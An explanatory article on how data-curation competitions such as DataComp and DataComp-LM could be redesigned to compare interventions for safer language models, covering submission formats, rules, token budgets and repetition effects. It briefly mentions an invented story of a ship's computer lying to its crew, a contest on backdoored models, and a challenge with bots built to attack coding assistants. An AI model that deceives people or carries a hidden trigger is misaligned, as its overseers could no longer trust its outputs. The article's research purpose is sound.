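# What Entrants May Do to a Shared Text Pool in Data Competitions for Safer Language Models

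## How a fixed-pool data competition works

In a data competition for language models, the organisers publish one large collection of documents, the pool, and a training program that nobody may change. Each entrant decides what text the program trains on. The organisers then train a model on each entry and score all the models on the same tests. Most machine-learning contests instead fix the dataset and have entrants compete on algorithms. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reversed this for models that match images with captions, and DataComp-LM later did the same for language models. Both contests reward capability, but a contest could also reward safety, for instance by counting how often a model helps with a harmful request. Its organisers would then have to decide how much entrants may change the text, because safety researchers have tried methods ranging from deleting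 documents to rewriting and labelling them.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining repeats a single exercise over and over. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the program tries to lower the loss

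L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The formula makes no distinction between a recipe for cake and a recipe for poison, and the model learns to continue either. Even research runs are large. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Midtraining continues the same task late in the process on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture of text. Post-training uses different tasks. The model first imitates example conversations (instruction tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other (preference optimization), and often goes on to reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for answers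 that a program verifies as correct. For scale, a 2026 research proposal on Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, lists 234,835 instruction examples, 272,898 preference pairs and 16,900 reinforcement-learning prompts.

A competition could fix its pool for pretraining or for midtraining. Geodesic Research, the British safety organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has moved away from full pretraining runs. It found that midtraining could be enough and lets it start from larger open models. Developers also told the group that they can adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that requires training a new model from scratch.

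### What the organisers hold constant

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, wrote the arrangement down compactly for Curation-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents take the place of human entrants. A task consists of a starting model M₀, a pool D, a budget B, a training procedure T, an evaluation suite E and some constraints, such as a ban on copying the test questions. The entrant supplies only a policy π, meaning a procedure that turns the pool into a training set π(D) no larger than B. The score is

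S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D))).

When two entries score differently, M₀, T and E are the same on both sides, so the cause lies in the data or in chance. (In a pretraining contest M₀ is simply an untrained network.)

Each element that a competition holds constant rules out one alternative explanation for a high score. This is easiest to see in contests that leave an element free. BabyLM (2026), a yearly challenge in learning language from little text, limits its main track to 100 million words but lets participants choose the model architecture. This suits its goal of efficient learning by any means, but an entry may win because of its architecture. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the starting model and most of the fine-tuning pipeline, but its agents search a public repository for data and choose the learning rate and batch size within a range. A higher score might therefore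 come from a lucky find in the repository, good selection, or a better learning rate.

The training budget is separate from the size of the dataset. Gadre and colleagues fix the number of examples that the model sees. At their largest scale, that number is 12.8 billion, so the model makes two passes over a dataset of 6.4 billion image-caption pairs and four over a dataset of 3.2 billion. If it made only one pass over each, it would get twice as much training on the larger dataset, and strict selection would look worse than it is. For language models, the corresponding quantity is the token budget.

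Chance still affects the scores. Kang and colleagues drew ten random sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, and the models trained on them averaged between 31.5 and 32.5 across eight tests. A lead of half a point on that benchmark therefore means very little without repeated runs. The Manifund proposal budgets for four repetitions of each safety intervention but only two of pretraining, which takes most of the money.

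### Five operations on a pool of three documents

In an invented example, the pool has three documents of 100 tokens each, and the token budget is 300. Document 1 is an encyclopedia entry on honeybees. Document 2 is a forum post that explains how to steal a certain make of car. Document 3 is a short story in which a ship's computer lies to its crew. An entrant who changes nothing trains a model on each document once.

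**Filtering** means choosing which documents to keep, drop or repeat, without changing their words. The obvious choice is to drop the forum post, which leaves a gap of 200 tokens to fill. If the entrant fills it by repeating the honeybee entry, the model is trained on nothing about car theft, but also on twice as much text about bees as the unfiltered model. The refill is therefore part of the intervention. Tice and colleagues filled such gaps by sampling at random from the documents they had kept.

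**Rewriting** replaces a document with a new version. A language model might turn the forum post into an article on how thieves defeat that car's lock and what an owner can do about it. This keeps the subject in the training text but removes the step-by-step instructions.

**Insertion** adds a document that is not a version of anything in the pool. Our entrant might write a fourth document, a story in which a ship's computer reports its own navigation error to the captain. The story takes up 100 tokens, so the entrant must remove other text to stay within this budget.

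With **control tokens**, an entrant can leave the forum post unchanged and put a marker in front of it that labels it as harmful. The model learns what kind of text tends to follow the marker. The model's operator can then steer it away from such text or watch for the marker as a warning sign.

**Ordering**, or a curriculum, changes the sequence of the training data but not its contents. The model might read the forum post at the start, when it can do very little, and the honeybee entry at the end, or the reverse.

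These operations overlap slightly. Adding a marker is also a small edit to a document. If a language model rewrites the forum post so freely that nothing of the original remains, the entrant has inserted a new document under the old one's number. Organizers who allow rewriting but forbid insertion therefore have to specify how much of the original must remain.

### What an entrant hands in

The format of a submission determines much of what entrants can do to the text pool, even before any rules apply. An entrant could submit one of four kinds of object.

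| Object | Filtering | Rewriting | Insertion | Control tokens | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of document identifiers | Yes, with repeats | No | No | No | No |
| Set of texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as ordinary text | No |
| Ordered stream of tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as ordinary text | Yes |
| Stream with per-token training instructions | Yes, down to single tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate control over learning the marker | Yes |

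For the invented pool, a list of identifiers might read "1, 1, 3". DataComp's filtering track takes entries in this form and permits duplicates. The organisers look up each number and train on the matching document, so entrants cannot add outside text and nobody has to check for it. Entrants also cannot change the wording of a document, or control the order of training if the training program shuffles the documents. Organisers could agree to train in the listed order or add a column for labels, but the list would then be a different kind of entry that lets entrants do more.

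When entrants submit a set of texts, the submission contains the documents themselves, some perhaps more than once. Entrants can write whatever they like, and the organisers no longer have automatic proof of where each text came from. They may be unable to distinguish a rewritten version of the forum post from an invented article on car security. To tell rewriting from insertion, they would need a manifest that ties every text to a source document, and a way to audit it. Curation-Bench accepts a dataset of images and texts, so Kang and colleagues could easily add a variant in which the agent rewrites the examples it selects.

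When an entrant submits an ordered stream, the organisers don't shuffle the documents, so the entrant controls both the overall curriculum and which documents are next to each other. Training programs commonly pack several documents into one window of text, and depending on the recipe, the model may use the earlier ones to predict the later ones. An entrant could use this to place a warning directly before a harmful document.

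The last object attaches a number wₜ to each token, and the program minimises the weighted sum Σₜ wₜ · (−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)). A weight of 1 means ordinary training. With a weight of 0, the model still reads the token as context for what follows but is not trained to produce it. In the forum post, an entrant can give a weight of 0 to the sentences that describe the theft and still train on the discussion around them. An entrant can also give a marker a weight of 0, so that the model uses it as context without learning to produce it.

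A competition that lets entrants assign weights to tokens is arguably no longer a data competition, because the weights change the loss, which is part of the training recipe. In Curation-Bench the organisers control this themselves, and the model learns only from the assistant's side of each conversation, whatever the entrant submits. A negative weight would train the model away from a token, so an entry full of negative weights is closer to a training algorithm than to a dataset. Organisers who accept weights would do well to limit them to 0 and 1.

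### Why safety researchers would want one

Developers add most safety training after pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that this is brittle because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. Several groups have therefore changed the pretraining text, using different methods and measures. Tice and colleagues measure how often a model selects the misaligned action in a described scenario. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities. Maini and colleagues combined four data steps, beginning with a safety filter, so their overall result does not show what any single step would do on another group's corpus. These results cannot be compared on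 one scale to determine which operation improves safety most for a given number of tokens.

Researchers who want a controlled comparison have to rebuild other people's experiments. The proposal on Manifund budgets $772,950 for this, of which $742,500 is for computing time. Its first part would train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text, using one earlier study's alignment corpus and its test of about 400 preference pairs. The second part would train a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from a different corpus to match another study's pretraining, and would use the safety data and post-training of a third study. With the same data as one study and the same pretraining as the other, a difference in outcome has only one likely source. The project also aims to vary the training objective, which a data competition would rule out, but a shared pool and recipe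 would automatically provide the comparisons that concern text alone.

Even with a shared setup, a contest on small base models would leave some doubts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies had not investigated frontier models, post-training for reasoning, or realistic agentic tasks, and such a contest would have the same gap. The organisers could narrow it by making post-training part of the fixed recipe and scoring the models afterwards, though each entry would then take more compute.

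### No alignment-oriented competition so far

Nobody appears to have run or announced a data competition for safer language models by December 2026. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, accepted sixteen competitions, including a Steerability Challenge and a contest on interpretability, but none of their titles mentions training data for safety or alignment. The NeurIPS (2025) programme included DCVLR, a data-curation contest on reasoning about images, in which entrants could use any strategy to assemble up to 10,000 training examples. BabyLM supplies a detoxified corpus this year, but its goal is still sample-efficient learning. ParetoRSI-Gym has five domains (mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance), and none of them is safety.

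Safety contests exist too, but they hold other things constant. In the *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five university teams built safe coding assistants and five others built bots to attack them. In Anti-BAD (2025), participants repair language models that have already been post-trained and may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Anthropic has had AI agents search for methods that correct one alignment failure at a time, with about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents compete on method, are scored on safety benchmarks, and have no common text pool.

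The closest thing in form to a data competition for safety is *MOSAIC* (2026), an experiment by a single team. It starts every run from the same 8-billion-parameter model, allows one million tokens per round, and varies only the mixture of safety, over-refusal and instruction-following data. That model has already been through post-training, and no outside entrants take part. The written rules available for study therefore come from capability competitions, and the evidence on safety comes from separate studies that did not share a data pool.

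## What the existing competitions allow

DataComp and DataComp-LM each have a "filtering track", in which all training data must come from the pool. In this track, DataComp entrants choose among image-caption pairs and can't alter them, while DataComp-LM entrants may extract the text again from the original web pages, edit it, and have a language model paraphrase it. Each competition also has a track that allows outside data, called "bring your own data" in DataComp and "mixing" in DataComp-LM.

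### DataComp: choosing from a list

An entrant in DataComp's filtering track picks one or more of four scales (small, medium, large and xlarge), which set the number of image-caption pairs in the pool. The entrant then submits a list of identifiers for the chosen pairs and may include a pair more than once. Kang and colleagues, who gave AI agents the smallest pool, with 12.8 million pairs, say the agent can choose only which pairs to keep.

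Entrants who submit only a list of identifiers cannot rewrite the text, label it or set its order. The rules also forbid them to change the training procedure, including the optimizer, the architecture and the number of steps. A text competition under these rules could compare different harm filters or different refills, but no other kind of safety intervention.

Outside knowledge can still influence the selection. The organisers forbid entrants to run any code on the test images or to look at a model's predictions on them. But entrants may use the training images from the same tests and the names of the test categories. The organisers give the example of a filter that searches for "triceratops", a category in the image-recognition test ImageNet.

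A safety contest could draw the line in the same place. Entrants could filter for "vehicle theft" because the harm benchmark has a category of that name, but they could not run their filter on the benchmark's questions. Using category names is riskier here than with a topic like dinosaurs, because a filter built around them could improve the score while leaving the model just as likely to help with harms that the benchmark omits.

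DataComp strongly encourages entrants to publish their lists and the code that produced them, but does not require it. For safety entries, the organisers might prefer some lists to stay private, because when the pool is public, a list of the documents an entrant kept also reveals which ones they dropped. If the filter removed only text about weapons, anyone could use the missing identifiers to find that text in the pool.

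### Cleaning before the contest starts

DataComp's organisers filtered the pool before any entrant saw it. They ran the captions through Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments that gives each text a score from 0 to 1 in categories such as insult and threat. If any score was above 0.1, they discarded the caption and its image. In a sample of one million captions, 3.6% exceeded that threshold for general toxicity and 1.4% for insult. The organisers noticed that the classifier had trouble with multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo, and that some unsuitable captions remained.

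They used a second classifier to remove sexual images. They also removed near-duplicates of the test images, about 2.8% of the samples they had downloaded. Their download software blurs faces by default, which had little effect on scores. In one comparison, ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.7% to 28.2%.

This is reasonable preparation for a public dataset, but in a safety contest it would leave entrants few toxic captions to filter out, or to keep and label. DataComp-LM's main pools are much rawer because the organisers extracted the text from web pages and did no other cleaning, so the harmful documents are still there for entrants to deal with.

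### DataComp: bringing your own data

DataComp changes a few of the filtering rules for its open-source track. Entrants may add existing datasets to the pool or assemble one of their own. They may use the pool from any scale, or no pool at all. They still may not train on test images or use them to construct the dataset, and they may not change the training procedure.

Entrants who build their own dataset supply the text for each image, so they can rewrite captions, generate them, or add a marker to them. An entry in this track may combine several of these changes, and its score alone isn't enough to tell which one helped.

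The organisers' remedy is a disclosure checklist. Entrants state whether they included images from the evaluation tasks and, if so, from which datasets. They also name any existing dataset they used. Those who curated their own data provide the images or their web addresses, the accompanying text, and a list of the safety steps they took, such as blurring faces and filtering explicit content. The checklist allows finer comparisons between entries, but entrants don't have to report how much each source or step contributed. In a safety contest, they would need to report at least the number of tokens each operation changed.

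The organisers also reserve the right to run their own safety code on data that participants provide, and to disqualify entries that fall short.

### DataComp-LM: submitting the result of a pipeline

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, moved the format to language models, with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They published the rules in June 2024 and issued a fourth version of the paper in April 2025. The instructions in the competition's code repository, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DataComp for Language Models*, divide the work into five steps:

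1. selecting raw sources
2. processing the data
3. tokenizing and shuffling
4. training the model
5. evaluating it

Entrants must use the organisers' scripts for steps 3 to 5 to appear on the leaderboard. They may write their own code for step 2. In the filtering track, the organisers also fix the source, so entrants compete on processing.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the pool. The first is fairness, because the size and quality of the starting data affect how much processing is needed and how good the result is. With a common starting point, the comparison can focus on technique. The second is relevance to very large models. If the pool were enormous and the token budget small, an entrant could keep less than a thousandth of the text, but a filter that strict could not produce the trillions of tokens that a frontier model needs.

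The argument from fairness applies unchanged to safety. The argument from scale is weaker if the contest concerns midtraining, because developers select a much smaller mixture at that stage. An entrant who searches a huge pool for a few thousand especially useful documents might then be using a method that a developer could copy.

Besides the raw pools, the organisers offer versions that have been through every step of their own pipeline except the last filter. These are convenient for entrants who want to test only a replacement for that filter. But they don't correspond exactly to processed versions of the raw pools, so the organisers keep entries that start from them on a separate leaderboard from entries that start from the raw pools.

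### Extraction, editing and paraphrase

Common Crawl stores web pages in archives called WARC files, and the organisers used a program to extract the readable text. Entrants in the filtering track may use a different extraction method, but the DataComp-LM FAQ requires them to start from exactly the same WARC files.

Text extraction can change what a model learns from a document. In the invented pool of three documents, one is a forum post on stealing a car. If other users replied that the method is illegal and that one of them had been taken to court for using it, an extractor that discards comments would keep the instructions but remove the warning. A different extractor would keep both. Two entrants who chose different extractors could therefore train their models on different text without writing any themselves.

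Entrants may also use text modifiers, which are functions that change the words inside a document, for instance by deleting boilerplate. With a modifier, an entrant could cut the theft instructions out of the forum post and keep the rest of the discussion. In DataComp's filtering track, the entrant could only keep or drop the whole post.

The most generous rule lets entrants use models, including ones trained on outside data, to judge or paraphrase documents. The organisers' own baseline dataset relies on this rule for its final filter, a small classifier trained on a collection of instructions and answers and on posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier keeps web pages that resemble these examples, but the examples themselves don't have to enter the language model's training set.

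A paraphrasing model can let in much more. The decision to keep or drop a document conveys at most one bit of information. A new version of 500 tokens, written with a vocabulary of about 50,000, could in principle convey

500 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 7,800 bits.

Real prose is predictable, so it carries far less information than this, but still enough to hold an entire article that was never in the pool.

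For this reason Li and colleagues reject submissions that use paraphrase as a "backdoor" for external data. Their example is a model that turns pool documents into text it has memorised. Suppose an entrant gives such a model the honeybee entry, and the model returns an encyclopedia article on ants, word for word. The new document is nominally derived from a pool document, but all its content comes from outside the pool.

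The clause describes an abuse but sets no measurable limit. It doesn't specify how much of the original must survive, or how the organisers would tell a paraphrase from smuggled content. This may be good enough for capability work, where a rewrite typically presents the same facts more clearly. Safety rewrites are harder to judge because they may need new content. A model turning the forum post into advice for car owners has to supply the advice, which the post did not contain. An entrant who wants documents to include a correction or a reason for refusing has the same problem. A strict reading of the clause would make many honest safety rewrites doubtful, while a loose one would let an entrant add almost anything.

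Entrants may use the test data only for evaluation and for decontamination, which means removing test questions from the training text. They also may not filter or paraphrase text with a model that was trained on the test data. Entrants can check this for a small classifier they trained themselves, but usually not for a commercial language model they use for paraphrasing, which may well have been trained on a publicly available safety benchmark.

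### The mandatory script and the global shuffle

After processing the text, the entrant must run the organisers' script, which turns it into tokens and shuffles it across the whole dataset. The shuffle removes any curriculum the entrant has built into the order of the text, so an entrant cannot arrange for the forum post to come early in training and the honeybee entry late. The example settings in the repository cut the text into sequences of 2,049 tokens, each of which yields 2,048 predictions because the first token has nothing before it.

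The shuffle keeps the order of text inside a document, as long as the document fits in one sequence. An entrant could put a warning at the top of the forum post and be fairly sure that the model processes the warning first. The entrant could also join two pool documents into one so that they stay together. The rules do not forbid this, although it restores a little of the control over neighbouring texts that the shuffle removes.

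The script also limits what entrants can do with control tokens. The required format has one document per line, with its content in a "text" field. An entrant can put a marker such as "[harmful]" in that field, but the tokenizer will break it into ordinary word pieces. The entrant can't add a new symbol to the model's vocabulary, because the organisers supply the tokenizer. The entrant also can't exempt the marker from the loss, because that would mean changing the training code.

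The evaluation script is also fixed, which is an even greater obstacle. Someone who trains a model on labelled text often wants to put the favourable label in front of each question when using the model. DataComp-LM permits labels in the training text but gives entrants no way to add them to the test questions. To measure this technique fairly, a safety contest would have to let each entry declare a short prefix for the organisers to add to each question.

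### Who runs the training

In DataComp-LM, participants train and evaluate the models themselves, using the organisers' code. They submit the evaluation file through a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository. Record files link each dataset to the model trained on it and each model to its scores.

This is because repeating every run to check it would soon exhaust the organisers' budget. According to the repository, one run takes 26 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, at the smallest scale and 7,300 hours, or about ten months, at the largest.

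But the organisers then have to rely on documentation to enforce their rules, because they can't check a paraphrased document automatically the way they could check an identifier. Li and colleagues therefore require entrants to document the main components of their submission and to make the dataset, or working code that reproduces it, freely available. Other researchers can then look for text added against the rules.

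This openness would be riskier in a safety contest, where an entrant may have good reasons not to release a classifier trained on dangerous chemistry or a labeled collection of harmful documents. A possible compromise would be to give a few auditors private access, though fewer people would then look for mistakes.

When everyone follows the recipe, the comparisons are informative. The repository lists two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 280 billion tokens. The one trained on the organisers' baseline dataset scores 50.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scores 37.3%. The same table includes models such as Llama 3, whose developers used another recipe and 15 trillion tokens. Their scores are useful reference points, but readers can't use them to isolate the effect of the data.

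### The mixing track and the problem of unsafe entries

DataComp-LM's mixing track lets entrants use any freely available source that contains no test data, without requiring them to start from the pool. They must document their sources, the weight they gave to each, and the ratio of training tokens to the size of their own pool. These requirements are more precise than DataComp's checklist and would let a reader see, for example, that 1% of an entry's training text came from invented stories about honest machines. The tokenization script, the shuffle and the fixed recipe still apply.

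Under the FAQ, external data must also meet the organisers' own safety standards, and the organisers may exclude data that doesn't. DataComp has a similar clause, as described above. DCVLR, the 2025 contest on reasoning about images, went further by requiring every team to submit its datasets for moderation before competing. The organisers screened for hateful and toxic content and for overlap with the test sets. They also limited each team to three datasets on the leaderboard, which restricted how often a team could adjust its data in response to the scores.

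Such screening protects organisers who host or redistribute the data. It also means that DataComp-LM's organisers could exclude a toxic document that an entrant brings to the mixing track, even though an entrant in the filtering track may keep the same document if it was already in the pool. This hardly matters in a capability contest, but in a safety contest it could disqualify some of the most relevant entries, such as those that add labelled harmful text or stories in which an AI system deceives people and is exposed. A toxicity classifier scores the words in a document, not the entrant's purpose in adding it. Organisers could instead require that hazardous material stay in a restricted environment, and judge the trained model rather than the tone of each document.

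### BabyLM counts the helper's reading too

BabyLM, by contrast, lets participants build their own dataset within the main track's limit of 100 million words. They also choose the architecture and training method, so they may label the text and present it in any order. The 2025 rules added a limit of ten epochs, or passes over the data, so a model may be trained on at most one billion words in total, counting repeats.

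BabyLM restricts helper models much more than DataComp-LM does. If a participant uses an auxiliary model to generate or alter text, the data used to train that model counts toward the 100-million-word limit. A paraphraser trained on a large part of the web exceeds the limit through its training data alone. The 2025 competition made an exception in a separate interaction track, where approved outside models could act as teachers, but the text they produced counted toward the learner's limit.

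Under this rule, no outside text can reach the learner through a helper model without being counted. The rule suits a contest about how much a model can learn from as many words as a child hears. It would be too restrictive for a safety contest, because most rewriting methods depend on a model that can identify why a document is harmful, and a model can't learn to do that from 100 million words.

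### A new benchmark with a ready-made mixture

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) extended the series to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The pool combines 160 existing datasets and holds 6 trillion tokens of image-caption pairs, documents that interleave images and text, plain text, and instruction data. Participants train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 billion to 200 billion tokens and evaluate them on up to 52 benchmarks.

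Farina and colleagues list filtering, mixing, formatting and sampling as strategies that participants can test. They use "mixing" to mean the proportions of different types of data in the training set, whereas in DataComp-LM only the mixing track allows outside sources. Changing the proportions within a fixed pool means choosing which documents to keep or repeat, which is filtering in the broad sense. Formatting may alter how an example is presented to the model, but the list does not include paraphrase, newly written documents, labels or a reading order.

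The two benchmarks in the series that include text have led to different advice about filtering. Li and colleagues found that filtering with a model was the key to a good training set. Farina and colleagues found that the mixture mattered and filtering did not, and that mixtures heavy in instruction data improved more with scale than those heavy in captions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 percentage points above the result for the best earlier open dataset.

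The pools probably account for much of this difference. Raw web text contains a lot of rubbish, so a good filter has plenty to remove. Other people had already selected the 160 datasets for training, which leaves less rubbish and makes the balance between them more important. The results of a safety contest would also depend on its pool. Filters might look like the best intervention if the pool were raw web text, but if the organisers had included a few sets of safety dialogues or stories about well-behaved AI systems, choosing the right amount of those might win. Including them would also let entrants compare different amounts of synthetic text in a filtering track, without anyone having to check where each document came from.

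### Pools that shrink

A fixed pool can shrink over time. DataComp distributes the web addresses of its images along with their captions, and each participant downloads the images from the original sites. Sites close and owners take pictures down, so someone who downloads the pool later may get fewer images. Researchers still use the benchmark years after its release. For example, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) uses it to test a new data selection method.

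Once images have disappeared from the pool, the same list of identifiers produces a different training set than it did in 2023. If a new method scores slightly below an old one, the missing images may be the reason, and they may not be a random sample of the pool. The fairest comparison is to rerun the old method on the remaining pool, which requires another training run for each old method.

DataComp-LM avoids most of this trouble because its organisers host the extracted text and Common Crawl keeps the archives. A safety contest should also host its text, but harmful documents are likely to attract removal requests, and each removal would change the part of the pool that the contest is about. Numbering the versions of the pool and giving each its own leaderboard would at least keep people from comparing scores across versions.

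### The rules side by side

In the table, "as text" means an entrant can write a marker into a document but cannot add it to the vocabulary or change how the model learns it. The BabyLM row follows the 2025 rules for the main track. For DataComp-VLM, "not listed" means Farina and colleagues do not name the operation among their four strategies.

| Competition and track | Filtering | Rewriting | Insertion | Control tokens | Ordering |
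|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, filtering | Yes, with repeats | No | No | No | No |
| DataComp, bring your own data | Yes | Yes, as the entrant's own data | Yes, subject to safety checks | As text, in captions | No |
| DataComp-LM, filtering | Yes, with repeats | Yes, including paraphrase, but no smuggled outside data | No | As text, but not in test questions | Only within a document |
| DataComp-LM, mixing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if public and acceptably safe | As text, but not in test questions | Only within a document |
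| BabyLM, main track | Yes | Yes, if the helper's training data fits the word limit | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
| DataComp-VLM | Yes, including proportions and sampling | Formatting only | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

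## What counts against the budget

An operation that two competitions both permit may use much of the budget in one and little in the other, depending on what the organisers count. A "fixed budget" could limit the number of training tokens, the amount of distinct text in the training set, the size of the pool, or the computing power an entrant uses to prepare the data.

In the invented pool of three documents, an entrant who drops the forum post and repeats the honeybee entry fills the 300-token budget with only 200 unique tokens. An entrant who has a language model rewrite the forum post at the same length keeps 300 unique tokens, but the rewriting takes compute that a count of training tokens doesn't include.

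| Quantity | Symbol | DataComp, filtering | DataComp-LM, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | D | Fixed at each scale, in image-caption pairs | Fixed at each scale |
| Unique tokens | U | Entrant's choice | Entrant's choice |
| Pool size | P | Fixed, equal to D | Fixed, about 57 times D |
| Preparation compute | none | No limit | No limit |

Unique tokens are hard to count because the web is full of copies. The baseline dataset that Li and colleagues built holds 3.8 trillion tokens. About 2 trillion remain after removing exact copies of documents, and about 1 trillion after removing near-copies as well. An entrant who lists every document once may therefore still train on some texts several times. Rewriting also complicates the count, since five paraphrases of one web page repeat the same facts in different words. To compare entries by unique tokens, organisers would have to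 run the same deduplication program on all of them and ask for the source of each paraphrase.

### Pool size and the price of a strict filter

If an entrant keeps a share k of the pool, the number of passes over the kept text is

R = D / (k · P).

In DataComp, the pool is as large as the number of samples seen in training, so an entrant who keeps a fraction k of the pool trains on that part R = 1/k times. Keeping 30%, for example, means about 3.3 passes. Gadre and colleagues fixed the pool but not the dataset size because people who build datasets can choose the final size but can't use more data than the source contains. Their best model was trained on 1.4 billion of the pool's 12.8 billion pairs, even though this meant seeing each pair about nine times.

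DataComp-LM's pool is much larger relative to its budget. At the smallest scale, entrants get 469 billion tokens to fill a budget of 8.2 billion, and at the largest, 15.7 trillion to fill 276 billion. The pool is about 57 times the budget at all five scales, so an entrant can discard 98% of it and train without repeating any text.

Even so, a good quality filter removes most of this surplus. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the organisers' full cleaning pipeline to a small sample of the pool, and it kept 2.1% of the tokens. At the largest scale, that would leave about 330 billion tokens. A harm filter could then remove 16% of those before the entrant had to repeat any text.

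A large pool also helps an entrant who is looking for rare text. Suppose an entrant wants to find, rather than write, enough descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to make up 1% of the training text. At DataComp-LM's largest scale, that is 2.8 billion tokens, or one in every 5,700 tokens in the pool. If the pool were only as large as the budget, such text would have to make up 1% of the pool, or the entrant would have to repeat the text they found.

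### What a repeated token is worth

Whether repetition matters depends on how much a model still learns from text it has already trained on. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 passes. For each repeated run they looked up how much fresh text, U_eq, a model of the same size needs to reach the same loss. The value of a repeated token is then

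η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

For example, if a model trained for two passes over 100 billion tokens is as good as one trained once on 190 billion, the second pass was worth 90 billion fresh tokens, so η is 0.9.

Chai and Xiong found that a second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text at every training length they tried. Later passes were worth less. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter (DataComp-LM uses 20 at its smallest scale), repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after four to five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

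They also fitted a formula for the harm done when repeated text takes the place of fresh text:

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) · N / U,

where N is the number of parameters and ΔL is the extra loss in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text. This makes it possible to estimate what DataComp's pool ratio would do to a text contest. Take a model of 412 million parameters, a budget of 8.2 billion tokens and a pool of the same size. An entrant who keeps 30% of the pool loses about 0.007 bits per byte to repetition. One who keeps 10% loses about 0.10, or fourteen times as much. With DataComp-LM's pool neither would lose anything, so a strict harm filter might do badly in the first contest and well in the second for reasons unrelated to harm.

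Two runs with the same number of repeats can end with different losses. Chai and Xiong found that replaying blocks of text one after another, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. (DataComp-LM's mandatory shuffle prevents this.) Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents was also worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that when repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, a medium-sized set replayed many times did more damage than a tiny set replayed even more often or a large one replayed a few times. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model was only as good as one trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute.

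Entrants who fill the gap left by a harm filter by repeating a small collection of chosen documents risk overfitting. The risk grows with the size of the model if the collection doesn't grow too. In Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. The risk may also depend on the architecture. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than dense models, the kind both DataComp competitions train.

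All of this evidence concerns how well a model predicts text. The organizers of a safety contest would need to test separately whether a third pass over a set of safety documents makes the model safer.

### When no filter beats every filter

Filters look best when compute is scarce. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked what happens when it isn't. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's pool and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest, which only requires a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest was the 2.1% version described above. They trained models of several sizes on each version for longer and longer, then compared the best loss each version could reach at any model size and any training length:

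L*(dataset) = min over model size and training length of the loss.

A competition does the opposite and fixes both the model size and the training length.

With a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters, given enough passes over the data. The researchers then scrambled the word order of extra web pages and mixed them into the sample, at up to eight times its size. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except with the largest amount, where it was still improving when training stopped.

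The larger the pool, the more training it takes before unfiltered text produces a better model than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with the output of RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text became better after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it became better on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would become better at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs.

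DataComp-LM's scales are far from this. Its largest training run takes 1.1 × 10²² operations, and because the pool is 57 times the budget, a model trained on unfiltered text uses less than 2% of it. The organisers found that the ranking of ten methods at 400 million parameters largely matched the ranking at 7 billion, with a correlation of 0.885. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' results, since the pool grew in proportion to the budget and no model came close to a full pass over the pool.

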